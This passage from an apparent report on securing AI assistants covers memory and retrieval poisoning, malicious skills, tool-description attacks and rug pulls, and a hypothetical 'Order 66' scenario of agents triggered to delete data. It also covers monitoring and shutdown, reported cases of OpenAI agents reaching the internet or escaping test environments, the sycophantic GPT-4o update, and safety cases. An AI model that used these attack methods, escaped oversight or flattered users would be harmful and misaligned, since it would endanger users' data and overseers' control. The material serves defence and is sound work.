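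Later attacks needed less poisoned text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used one text per question and reported better results than earlier attacks. AgentPoison (2024) planted examples that the search would return only when a request contained a trigger. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, but the attacker needed direct access to the store. In an office, anyone who can edit a shared folder may have that access.

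### Malicious skills and tool descriptions

An attacker can hide malicious content in three parts of a skill, according to *MalSkillBench* (2026): the description that helps the assistant choose a skill, the written instructions, and the scripts. Antivirus software may catch a malicious script, but it may miss an instruction to keep quiet about a security warning, because the instruction is written in ordinary English.

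Such skills are already in circulation. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from two public registries, or about 0.16%. The most common techniques were running a script downloaded from elsewhere, changing the agent's decisions and stealing credentials. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that attackers planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, about 20% of the total. In June 2026, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, described a separate case in which a fake skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" had tricked developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps.

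A skill's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. During the ClawHavoc campaign, the marketplace accepted uploads from any account more than a week old, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it was malicious. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes automated accounts that downloaded malicious skills in bulk and gave them good reviews. It also notes that deleting a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove copies elsewhere, so a firm has to find and delete its own.

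Connectors carry a similar risk because the model reads each tool's description to decide how to use it. The security company Invariant Labs built a tool whose description told the agent to read the user's login keys and include them in an innocent-looking tool call. The malicious tool didn't need access to the keys, because the agent could read them with another tool. A malicious tool's description can also change how the agent uses a trusted email tool. In a "rug pull", the tool's author replaces a harmless description with a malicious one after the user has approved the tool.

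Ordinary malware can also alter an assistant's settings. In May 2026, an attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages in npm, a public software library. The attack added a command to the settings of Anthropic's coding assistant, and this command stole credentials again at the start of every session. Deleting the infected package would have left the command in place.

### The "Order 66" analysis

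*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical large-scale attack that combines these weaknesses. The scenario is called "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that makes soldiers with hidden implants turn on their commanders. Many agents carry a dormant rule, perhaps from a popular skill or a shared memory. Months later, an ordinary-looking email activates the rule, and the agents delete every file and backup they can reach.

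The large-scale disaster can happen only if six conditions all hold. An attacker has to implant the rule, the rule has to survive until it is needed, and something has to trigger it. The agents need permission to act and valuable data within reach, and the victims have to fail to contain the damage or recover. Defenders can therefore prevent the disaster by preventing any one of these conditions.

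The attack also has to reach many agents. The rule could come with a widely used model or skill, enter through shared memory after release, or spread from agent to agent. Scanning new skills won't catch a rule that enters through shared memory, and blocking messages between agents doesn't help if they all installed the skill that carries it. The analysis therefore favours controls on permissions and backups, which work however the rule arrived.

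| Step | Evidence by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A hidden rule enters the weights or memory and activates later | Shown in laboratories |
| A rule spreads between agents | Shown on an isolated test system |
| An official update distributes a destructive instruction | Happened with Amazon Q, where a syntax error stopped it |
| Many agents destroy data together and recovery fails | Argued, never publicly observed |

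In the test of whether an attack could spread between OpenClaw agents, a single message made an agent copy the attacker's instructions into its startup file, follow them after restarting and pass them to other agents. The whole sequence worked in 63% of 2,250 trials. Running the agents in a sandbox stopped it completely, but none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

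The analysis also explains how an attack could keep spreading between two groups of agents when neither group could sustain it alone. Suppose each infected agent in group N infects, on average, 0.75 others in N and 0.40 in group S, while each one in S infects 0.45 others in S and 0.55 in N. Both within-group rates are below one, so the attack would die out in either group by itself. To find out whether it grows across the two groups, subtract each within-group rate from one and multiply the results, which gives 0.25 × 0.55, or about 0.14. The attack grows if the product of the cross-group rates is larger, and here it is, at 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. These rates are invented and can't be used to estimate how likely a real outbreak is.

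Each part of the scenario has worked in some system, which is the reason to take it seriously. But the systems were different, and a success rate from one experiment may not hold when an attacker has to chain the steps together. The analysis acknowledges this limit and makes no forecast. An attack on one firm is easier because it doesn't have to reach many agents. A false note about a supplier's bank details would be enough if the agent had permission to make payments.

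### Controlling what memory keeps

The easiest defence to add is an instruction telling the assistant not to save memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues used automated search to improve such an instruction. It cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 1.2%, and models still saved what users asked them to. An attack adapted to the instruction raised the rate to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still saved none of the false preferences or beliefs.

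Filters often miss false facts. The best filter Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. It wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless texts.

Write permissions work better because software can enforce them without judging the text. Das and colleagues measured their drawbacks on seven types of everyday task. These results are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable memory, after 100 harmless sessions.

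| Rule | Attack success | Average task success | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 85% | 99% | Nothing |
| Save only what the user typed | 5% | 89% | Most recall of the assistant's own suggestions |
| Save nothing after reading untrusted content | 5% | 71% | Anything learned while reading email |
| Limit each note to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Details in longer notes |
| Block sending after reading untrusted content or notes derived from it | 0% | 71% | Replies to email the assistant has just read |

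Saving only what the user typed looks like the best choice for the office assistant. The last rule is the most secure, but an email assistant that can't reply after reading the inbox isn't much use unless the employee sends each reply herself.

A less drastic approach is to record where each memory came from. *MemLineage* signs every entry and keeps a graph of which entries the assistant derived from which others. Without the graph, a conclusion the assistant drew from a stranger's email would look like its own work, a problem known as laundering. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that when software judges a memory by its content, attackers can earn high trust by sounding confident. It proposes setting a memory's trust to the lower of its source and content scores, and applying the same limit to anything derived from it. If an unknown web page scores 0.2 as a source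 and its text scores 0.9, the memory gets 0.2.

The drawback is that true information from strangers, such as a new client's phone number, also gets low trust. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) warns that attack success rates don't reveal this kind of loss, so a firm has to measure it separately. The paper also describes a computer-checked proof that tracking content or derivation can't fully stop laundering. The system also has to permanently record each memory's origin when saving it, and raise the memory's authority only after independent confirmation.

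Forcepoint suggests quarantining suspicious memories. For example, if a new note contradicts an old one about the firm's travel provider, the software holds the new note until the employee confirms it. Notes about payments or bank details get extra scrutiny whatever their source. These checks interrupt the employee more often and increase approval fatigue.

Expiry dates help with temporary instructions. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an assistant reads a payment procedure that is valid until 30 June but saves it without the date, then sends a July payment to the wrong account. Expiry dates are weaker against a deliberate attack, because the 100 sessions in the *Trojan Hippo* test would take only two working weeks at ten sessions a day, and a limit that short would also delete useful preferences.

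Users can also read the assistant's notes and delete false ones. An employee may know that her firm has never used ABC Travel Support, which no filter could detect from the text. But TechRadar notes that many people never look at these settings, and some memory systems don't have a list users can read.

The firm can pin each add-on to an exact version by recording a hash of its scripts, instructions and tool descriptions. Any change then needs a new approval, which prevents rug pulls but delays security fixes. A publisher's signature shows who released the version. Pinning doesn't cover scripts that a skill downloads when it runs, which was the most common technique among the confirmed malicious skills. The firm therefore also has to block these downloads, which will stop some legitimate skills from working.

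### Restoring a clean memory

Deleting the original false note may not be enough, because the assistant can copy it into new notes. In the strongest attacks that Yang and colleagues tested, copies or altered notes were involved in 37% to 63% of the later tasks where poisoned content resurfaced. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that poisoned content can survive in summaries and search indexes.

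Assistants often lose genuine memories when asked to clean up their own memory. Chen and colleagues found that agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but kept all the required genuine memories while doing so in only 56.1%. Source records make cleanup easier because software can use them to delete everything that came from the hostile page. They were the most effective recovery tool in the *memorywire* (2026) tests. Content detectors scored 0.036 on a scale where doing nothing scores zero and a perfect recovery scores one.

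The alternative is to restore a backup from before the attack. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that this worked against all eight attacks tested if the backups were out of the agent's reach, since an attack could otherwise destroy them. Restoring also removes every genuine change made since the backup, so if the firm finds the false travel note after a month, the employee loses a month of notes. Before restoring, the firm should disconnect the assistant from any shared memory, or the assistant may copy the poisoned entries back.

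Restoring an assistant's memory doesn't undo what it has already done. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat a payment it has no record of making, or use a permission that someone has since withdrawn. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey describe any way to roll back an agent's state. Before restarting the office assistant, the firm should compare the assistant's restored task list with the bank's records and the sent mail.

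## Updates, monitoring, shutdown and retirement

Tests, signature checks and permission limits are evidence about one version of the office assistant. When the supplier sends its monthly update, or someone at the firm connects a new tool, some of that evidence stops applying.

### What a change can undo

| What changes | What it can undo | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Resistance to hostile emails, results of backdoor scans | Attack tests, scans and ordinary tasks |
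| System prompt | Any behaviour that depended on the old wording | Attack tests and ordinary tasks |
| Filter | Measured rates of missed attacks and false alarms | Both rates, on the same sample of mail |
| Tool | Limits on what a deceived assistant can do | A review of everything the assistant can now read, change and send |
| Supplier | Almost everything, including provenance | All of the above |

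The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Changing one sentence in the system prompt can alter every answer without changing the hash of the weights. Adding a calendar connector that can invite outsiders gives an assistant a way to send data out, even if the firm has blocked email. Fine-tuning on the firm's own harmless messages can activate a backdoor that was dormant in the published model.

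Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful when combined. OpenAI typically tests many small adjustments to a model independently, then combines them into one update. Ten adjustments have 45 possible pairs, so nobody is likely to test every combination. The supplier therefore has to test the finished version, even if it has already tested each adjustment.

### How a controlled change works

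Suppose the supplier wants to replace the assistant's model. A controlled change has six steps:

1. An engineer writes a request that lists the new files and their hashes, the reason for the change and the version to return to if it fails, and signs it.
2. Someone who didn't work on the change reviews and signs the request. The deployment software rejects any change without both signatures.
3. Testers repeat the old tests to find anything that has got worse (regression tests), and write new attacks against the new version.
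4. The supplier releases the new version to a small share of users.
5. A stop rule, which the team wrote before the release, sets out which results will end it.
6. If the rule applies, the supplier returns everyone to the earlier version, which is called a rollback.

The small release should last longer if the problem is rarer. Suppose customers start 100,000 sessions a day and 1% of them get the new version. If the update causes a serious error in one session in 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one error on the first day and a 95% chance within three days, but someone still has to notice it.

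Detecting an increase in a common problem takes more data. If employees reject 2% of the old version's drafts and 3% of the new version's, the supplier needs about 3,800 sessions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A small release is much better at finding accidents than attacks, because someone who has planted a backdoor can wait until every customer has the new version before triggering it. A small release also delays urgent security fixes, so suppliers need a faster route for these. It makes sense for that route to shorten the trial but keep the second signature, because otherwise an attacker could avoid review by calling a change urgent.

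The firm controls much less of this process than its supplier does. The firm can ask for advance notice, a version that doesn't change until the firm agrees, and a period when both the old and new versions are available. It can also keep its own set of typical tasks and hostile emails for testing each new version.

### The danger of rolling back

An old version may have flaws that the update fixed, and attackers may have learned about them from the supplier's release notes. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 18 times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A firm that went back from Astra to Sol because it preferred Sol's writing would give up most of that improvement.

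Attackers can cause a rollback. The old version's signature is still valid, so an intruder could offer that version to a server that checks only signatures. To prevent this, the supplier can set a minimum version number and have servers refuse anything older. Someone with many accounts could also flood the supplier with complaints about a new version to get it rolled back.

A strict minimum version may leave the firm no earlier version to return to if an update is faulty. The supplier could keep one older version and add each security fix to it, though this takes extra work every month. Otherwise, the firm could run an unpatched older version but block it from sending messages or making payments until a corrected update is ready.

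Rolling back the model does not change the assistant's memory. Any notes the faulty version saved will still influence the earlier version, and older software may ignore the labels that record where each note came from. The firm has to decide separately whether to restore the memory to an earlier state.

### Grok's altered system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, that the change was unauthorised and had circumvented the company's review process. Users noticed the strange answers, and the problem was over within a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI restored the previous prompt, The Decoder reports.

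This was a failure of integrity. Grok's weights hadn't changed, so checking their hash would have found nothing. A program that compared the running prompt with the last approved one could have raised an alarm within seconds.

xAI had already had a warning. In February, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. Users found the instruction because they could read Grok's prompt, and xAI removed it. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the system was working as it should. The events of May suggest otherwise, since one person could apparently still change the prompt without a reviewer's consent.

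After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, promised additional checks to prevent unreviewed changes, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't explain how the person got access, so outsiders can't tell whether the new checks fixed the weakness.

Grok failed again in July after an ordinary software update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update restored instructions xAI had stopped using. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, and the faulty version ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled it. Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed was missing from its published prompt history. xAI was publishing prompts by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. Outsiders can use public prompts to find tampering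 only if those prompts match what the chatbot is running.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was different because the company had authorised and tested the change. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

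OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI put the update through automated tests, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and users' approval was misleading because people often enjoy flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

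The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. A system prompt is much faster to change than a model. This is useful in an emergency, but it also means that an unauthorised change, like the one at xAI, can quickly affect every user.

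Two signatures and a hash check would have stopped the change to Grok's prompt but not the GPT-4o update, because the people in charge wanted to release that update. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy and a rule for stopping releases that gave weight to its testers' doubts. It has promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the metrics look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. In November 2026, OpenAI said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is some evidence that it is now willing to delay a release.

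OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small, so a firm that relied on ChatGPT would have had no reason to repeat its own tests.

### Monitoring an assistant in use

To investigate a problem, a firm needs to know what the assistant did and which version did it. A useful log records:

- the versions of the model, prompt, filters and tools
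- the user's request and the source of every document the assistant read
- every tool call, with its recipient and contents
- every note the assistant saved
- every action that a filter blocked or a person approved

The serving software should write this log, since the credential-stealing models in *SilentCall* left the theft out of their replies.

An assistant's behaviour can also drift, meaning it changes gradually without an attack, often because users have started giving it different work. The firm can send the assistant the same harmless test requests every day to help tell drift from an attack. Answers vary by chance, so the firm should repeat each request several times.

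| What the firm sees | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Test answers change for everyone on the same day | An update, whether or not the supplier announced it |
| Test answers change for one employee only | A false memory or an altered setting |
| Test answers stay the same, but alarms cluster around one sender, document or tool | An attack |
| Test answers stay the same, but alarms rise slowly across the firm | New kinds of work, or an attacker using many senders |

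The daily requests won't reveal a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses a similar method before it lets employees use a new model, replaying records of past work in its coding tool to see how the model behaves. After public release, OpenAI has AI agents and people look for misuse across several accounts at once, which can reveal an attacker who does only a little from each account.

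At a firm with 500 employees whose assistants each make 200 legitimate calls a day, the run-time monitor from *SilentCall* would raise about 1,730 false alarms daily. Checking them at two minutes each would take about seven people all day.

Monitoring in stages reduces this work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company uses during training and testing. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. People are called in when a serious breach seems likely. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

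The log also creates a privacy problem. It gathers employees' email, questions about their health and confidential contracts in one place, where a thief or a curious administrator could read them. A firm can limit who sees the contents, record each viewing, and delete them after, say, 30 days while keeping the names of tools and recipients for a year.

Deleting the contents early makes slow attacks harder to trace. If an attacker uses a web page to plant a false travel note and the employee acts on it five weeks later, the firm will already have deleted the page's text. Keeping the page's address and hash for longer would still let the firm find every note that came from the page.

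### How long it takes to stop a system

A firm can measure its ability to stop an assistant by the total time it takes to notice a problem, decide to act, and carry out the stop.

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training reached the internet without permission. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went out about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact with an outside service, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. No outsider attacked OpenAI, but a firm also needs to be able to stop an assistant that is following an attacker's instructions.

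OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and had itself attacked the system again. The pause ended on 1 October.

In November, OpenAI reported that it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system, counts those seconds from the decision to intervene, so the figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. If staff had decided to stop the September run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, a 35-second halt would have ended it about 16 minutes after the first contact instead of two hours and 42 minutes.

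Deciding to stop could still take much longer than the halt itself. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, staff have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. If the September alert was of this kind, they missed that deadline by about two hours. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something suspicious. Together, these targets allow about an hour between detection and a stop, so a faster halt shortens the total time very little.

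The speed of the halt matters most once someone has decided to act. An assistant that makes a tool call every five seconds would make 1,800 calls in two and a half hours, but only seven in 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 explains that the remaining delay occurs because OpenAI's servers briefly store each job's permission to run before checking it again. The company is trying to eliminate the delay.

The stop works on the servers that run the model, so it takes effect even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that output from OpenAI's most capable research models also stops if the control system fails. Stopping on failure is safer for research, but it lets anyone who can disable the control system shut down all that work. A hospital that depended on an assistant might reasonably choose to keep it running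 if the control system failed.

The 35 seconds apply to OpenAI's research systems, so the firm with the office assistant can't assume its supplier would be as fast. Stopping the model's output is also not enough, because a queued email may still go out and a script the assistant started may keep running. The firm also needs to cancel queued tasks and revoke the assistant's access to mail and files, and it should measure the time until the last outside action.

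OpenAI's automatic stop failed when the company needed it, so firms should test theirs in drills. Even 60 successful drills in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%. An executive order that California's governor signed in September calls for a kill switch for the most capable models and regular checks that it works. Stan notes that experts doubt a switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres and the developer may not control all of those centres.

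### Disclosing incidents

A firm can search its own logs for a problem only if its supplier says which versions were affected, when, and what to look for. Suppliers' explanations vary a lot. xAI said when Grok's prompt was changed in May but not how the change happened. Its July statement was more useful because it quoted the instructions responsible. OpenAI described the tests that the GPT-4o update had passed and the warnings the company had overruled.

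In September 2026, OpenAI published rules for disclosing cases of its models misbehaving. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Researchers and journalists had sometimes reported incidents before OpenAI did. Any employee can now propose an incident for disclosure, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI says it investigates safeguard failures even when they cause no harm.

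The rules are voluntary, and no industry-wide standard specifies what a developer must publish or how soon. OpenAI disclosed the incident of 20 September within five days, but one of the first six cases it published under the new rules, in which models invented sources, dated back to October 2025. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. The risk of a lawsuit could make other developers less willing to volunteer information.

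Details of an unfixed flaw help attackers, so publishing them immediately isn't always best. A supplier can still warn its customers privately and tell them which feature to turn off until it has fixed the flaw. The firm can ask for these warnings in its contract, with a deadline for sending them.

### Retiring an assistant

When the firm stops using the assistant, it should first revoke the assistant's keys to email, files and other services, including any that connectors hold. Closing the employee's chat window leaves these keys active, and a forgotten key is useful to a thief because nobody monitors its use. The firm can then try each old key to confirm that the service rejects it.

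Next, the firm has to delete the assistant's memory, including summaries, search indexes, backups and the supplier's copies. Any model that the supplier fine-tuned on the firm's email may have memorised parts of it, so the firm has to ask the supplier to delete that model too. If the firm needs some records for legal reasons or to investigate past incidents, it can keep them in an archive that no assistant can read.

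A firm also needs to delete old prompts and code, because a later update could bring them back, as happened with Grok in July. Deleting them conflicts with keeping an old version for rollback, so the firm should choose which version to keep and delete the rest.

Other products may depend on the assistant being retired. A billing program might send it invoices to sort, or a second assistant might read its notes. If the supplier automatically redirects these requests to a newer model, the firm has to test that change like any other. If nothing replaces the assistant, the billing program may stop working, so the firm should use the logs to find everything that still calls the assistant before switching it off.

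A supplier can delete every copy of a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published for download. It can remove the download page, announce any flaw and mark the signature as withdrawn, but this protects only people who check. Other copies, including compressed versions made by third parties, will keep running without security fixes. Before publishing the weights, a supplier therefore has to consider whether it might need to withdraw the model.

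## Safety cases and how they are reviewed

Before a firm uses an assistant, someone has to decide whether all the evidence, from test results to permission settings, shows that the assistant is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it.

Many AI researchers have borrowed their definition of a safety case from Britain's Ministry of Defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a version in which the case has to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for an assistant that drafts replies therefore doesn't cover the same assistant once it can make payments.

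### Origins in nuclear power, rail and aviation

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. At the time, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport usually demonstrated safety by following detailed design rules, such as a minimum thickness for a pipe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question this approach. A company could follow every rule without asking whether the whole plant was safe.

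A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, so the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the company gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator has to approve the safety case before licensing a company to build or operate. Aviation also uses safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in a standard notation.

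### The parts of a safety case

The developer of an assistant that only books meeting rooms might argue in three lines that the assistant can't leak files. The table shows how the two common notations, Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), would label each line in a diagram.

| Line of the argument | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't send files outside the firm | Claim, in an oval | Goal, in a rectangle |
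| Its only tool, which books rooms, can't send files | Claim, in an oval | Goal, in a rectangle |
| The test report on the booking tool | Evidence, in a rectangle | Solution, in a circle |

The first line is the top claim and the second is a sub-claim. The inference connecting them is that files can leave only through a tool. Developers write this inference in an argument box in CAE, or in a parallelogram called a strategy in GSN.

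A safety case should state the inference that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for presenting evidence for a claim about cyberattacks without an argument connecting the two. In the room-booking example, writing the inference down exposes a mistake. An answer that loads an outside image can send data without using a tool, as happened in EchoLeak.

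The case also needs a scope, meaning the conditions under which it holds. Here the scope might be version 4 of the assistant, used by employees, with one tool. An assumption is something the developer relies on without proving it, for example that nobody can add a second tool without a review.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The image problem is a defeater for the inference. If the booking tool can email attachments to outside guests, that is a defeater for the sub-claim. If the testers used version 3, that is a defeater for the evidence.

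### How an attacker changes the argument

Suppose a safety valve sticks once in every 10,000 uses during testing. If the factory keeps using it in the same way, the rate will probably stay about the same, because nobody is trying to make it stick. But an attacker who finds the one email in 10,000 that deceives an assistant will send that email every time, so the failure rate measured in testing may not hold.

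Backup protections are also less reliable against an attacker. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the "barrier argument" among the standard types of argument. It holds that if one safeguard fails, another will catch the problem. If a filter misses 1% of hostile emails and a human reviewer also misses 1%, only one in 10,000 gets past both, if their mistakes are independent. But an attacker can look for a message that fools both, such as a plausible invoice from a real supplier. That message could have a nearly 100% chance of getting through.

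A safety case that covers attacks has to specify the attackers and how often they can try. It also has to state how quickly someone would notice a failed defence, what they would do next, and when its test results expire.

Engineers have traditionally treated safety cases and security cases as separate fields. Feakins and colleagues cite earlier work that found significant differences between the two, so experience with safety cases for aircraft and power stations may not carry over to AI assistants under attack.

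### The debate over safety cases for AI

Buhl and colleagues argue that developers of the most capable models should write safety cases because people can find faults more easily in an explicit argument than in a collection of test reports. When a piece of evidence changes, for example because attackers have learned to beat a filter, readers can also trace which conclusions depend on it.

Fixed rules are usually public, easy to check and the same for everyone, whereas reviewing a safety case takes expertise and judgement. But rules go out of date. For example, if a law had required one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, companies could have kept obeying it after the defence stopped working.

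Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit leading AI developers, because the technology changes quickly and a few rich companies can afford them. By the same reasoning, a small firm that builds an assistant on someone else's model might do better with rules.

Early AI safety cases will probably rely on inability arguments, which claim that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues expect these arguments to fail as models improve, so developers will have to argue that their safeguards work. But for an assistant, some inability arguments can still hold as the model improves. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that outside software enforces, such as a list of approved tools, from limits that depend on the model refusing. The software limits still hold when an attacker deceives the model.

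Feakins and colleagues think the AI literature has borrowed the idea of safety cases but departed from the methods behind them. They mainly object that AI safety cases usually concentrate on the finished model. Testers look for dangerous behaviour, don't find it, and conclude that the model is safe to release. Aircraft manufacturers also run tests, but aircraft are safe largely because of decisions engineers made throughout the design.

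Developers are expected to start with a list of hazards and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They first try to eliminate each hazard, then to make it less likely or less severe. Someone with authority has to accept whatever risk remains. In Britain, this risk has to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company can stop only when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

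Backdoors support this criticism because tests of a finished model can easily miss them, so a developer also needs evidence about its data and staff from before and during training. But the criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting the case early in development and updating it after release.

AI developers rely heavily on tests of the finished system because, as Lee and colleagues explain, they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Aircraft designers, by contrast, specify what each part should do. A firm that builds on another company's model may not know when that model changes. Arguments about AI therefore have to rest more on observed behaviour, and developers have to keep revising them. For most attacks, developers need both controls on how a system is built, such as where its data comes from, and tests of the result.

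Lee and colleagues also reviewed 112 studies, mostly on safety cases for AI, and found three common weaknesses. Some authors claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. Many didn't say whether their evidence was recent, independent or repeatable. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release.

The researchers offer reusable templates that make authors fill in these details, including the events that would require new evidence. A template makes omissions easier to see, but a developer can still fill in every field badly. The researchers illustrate their approach with a government system that evaluates tenders, but one case is not enough to show that templates lead to better decisions. One argument they list, that a system is safe because it resembles another safe system, needs particular care because an attacker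 may need only one difference between the two, such as an extra tool.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, but it admits that making these as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines mainly concern models that misbehave during training, but a company could use the same review process for attacks by outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release.

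### An example for safeguards against misuse

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of harm. They imagine a model that could help amateurs cause large-scale harm, for instance by making a pathogen. The developer can't argue that the model is incapable, so it argues that its safeguards make misuse too slow for most attackers. It gathers the evidence in four steps:

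1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need the model to answer.
2. The developer pays a red team to get past the safeguards, and records how many useful answers each member obtains over time.
3. When a red-teamer would have lost an account, the developer adds time to their score instead of banning them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.
4. Experts estimate how many people attempt this harm each year, how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given time.

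The expected harm per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers persist, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t.

Safeguards change p(t) by slowing attackers. An attacker who needs r answers and can use Q per day takes r/Q days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the same work takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time estimated from the red team's results. The developer calculates R for the protected assistant and subtracts R for a world without the assistant.

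In a simplified version with invented numbers, 20 people a year attempt the harm, and each succeeds if they persist long enough. The safeguards add 75 days of work.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 5% | 1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 40% | 8 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 135 | 10% | 2 |

The assistant would add seven successes a year without safeguards and one with them. The developer then has to compare the figure with safeguards to the threshold it set in advance.

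The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work. That result depends on the numbers the researchers chose.

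The table shows four of the sub-claims with the evidence offered for each, along with a defeater that a reviewer might raise.

| Sub-claim | Evidence in the example | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk through only one route to harm | Experts' assessment of capability tests | The experts missed a route |
| Red-teamers are more competent than amateur attackers | Their credentials, pay and resources | Thousands of outsiders may find something that a small team missed |
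| The model behaves in tests as it will in use | Reasons to think that nobody would poison it to help amateurs | Someone poisoned it for another purpose |
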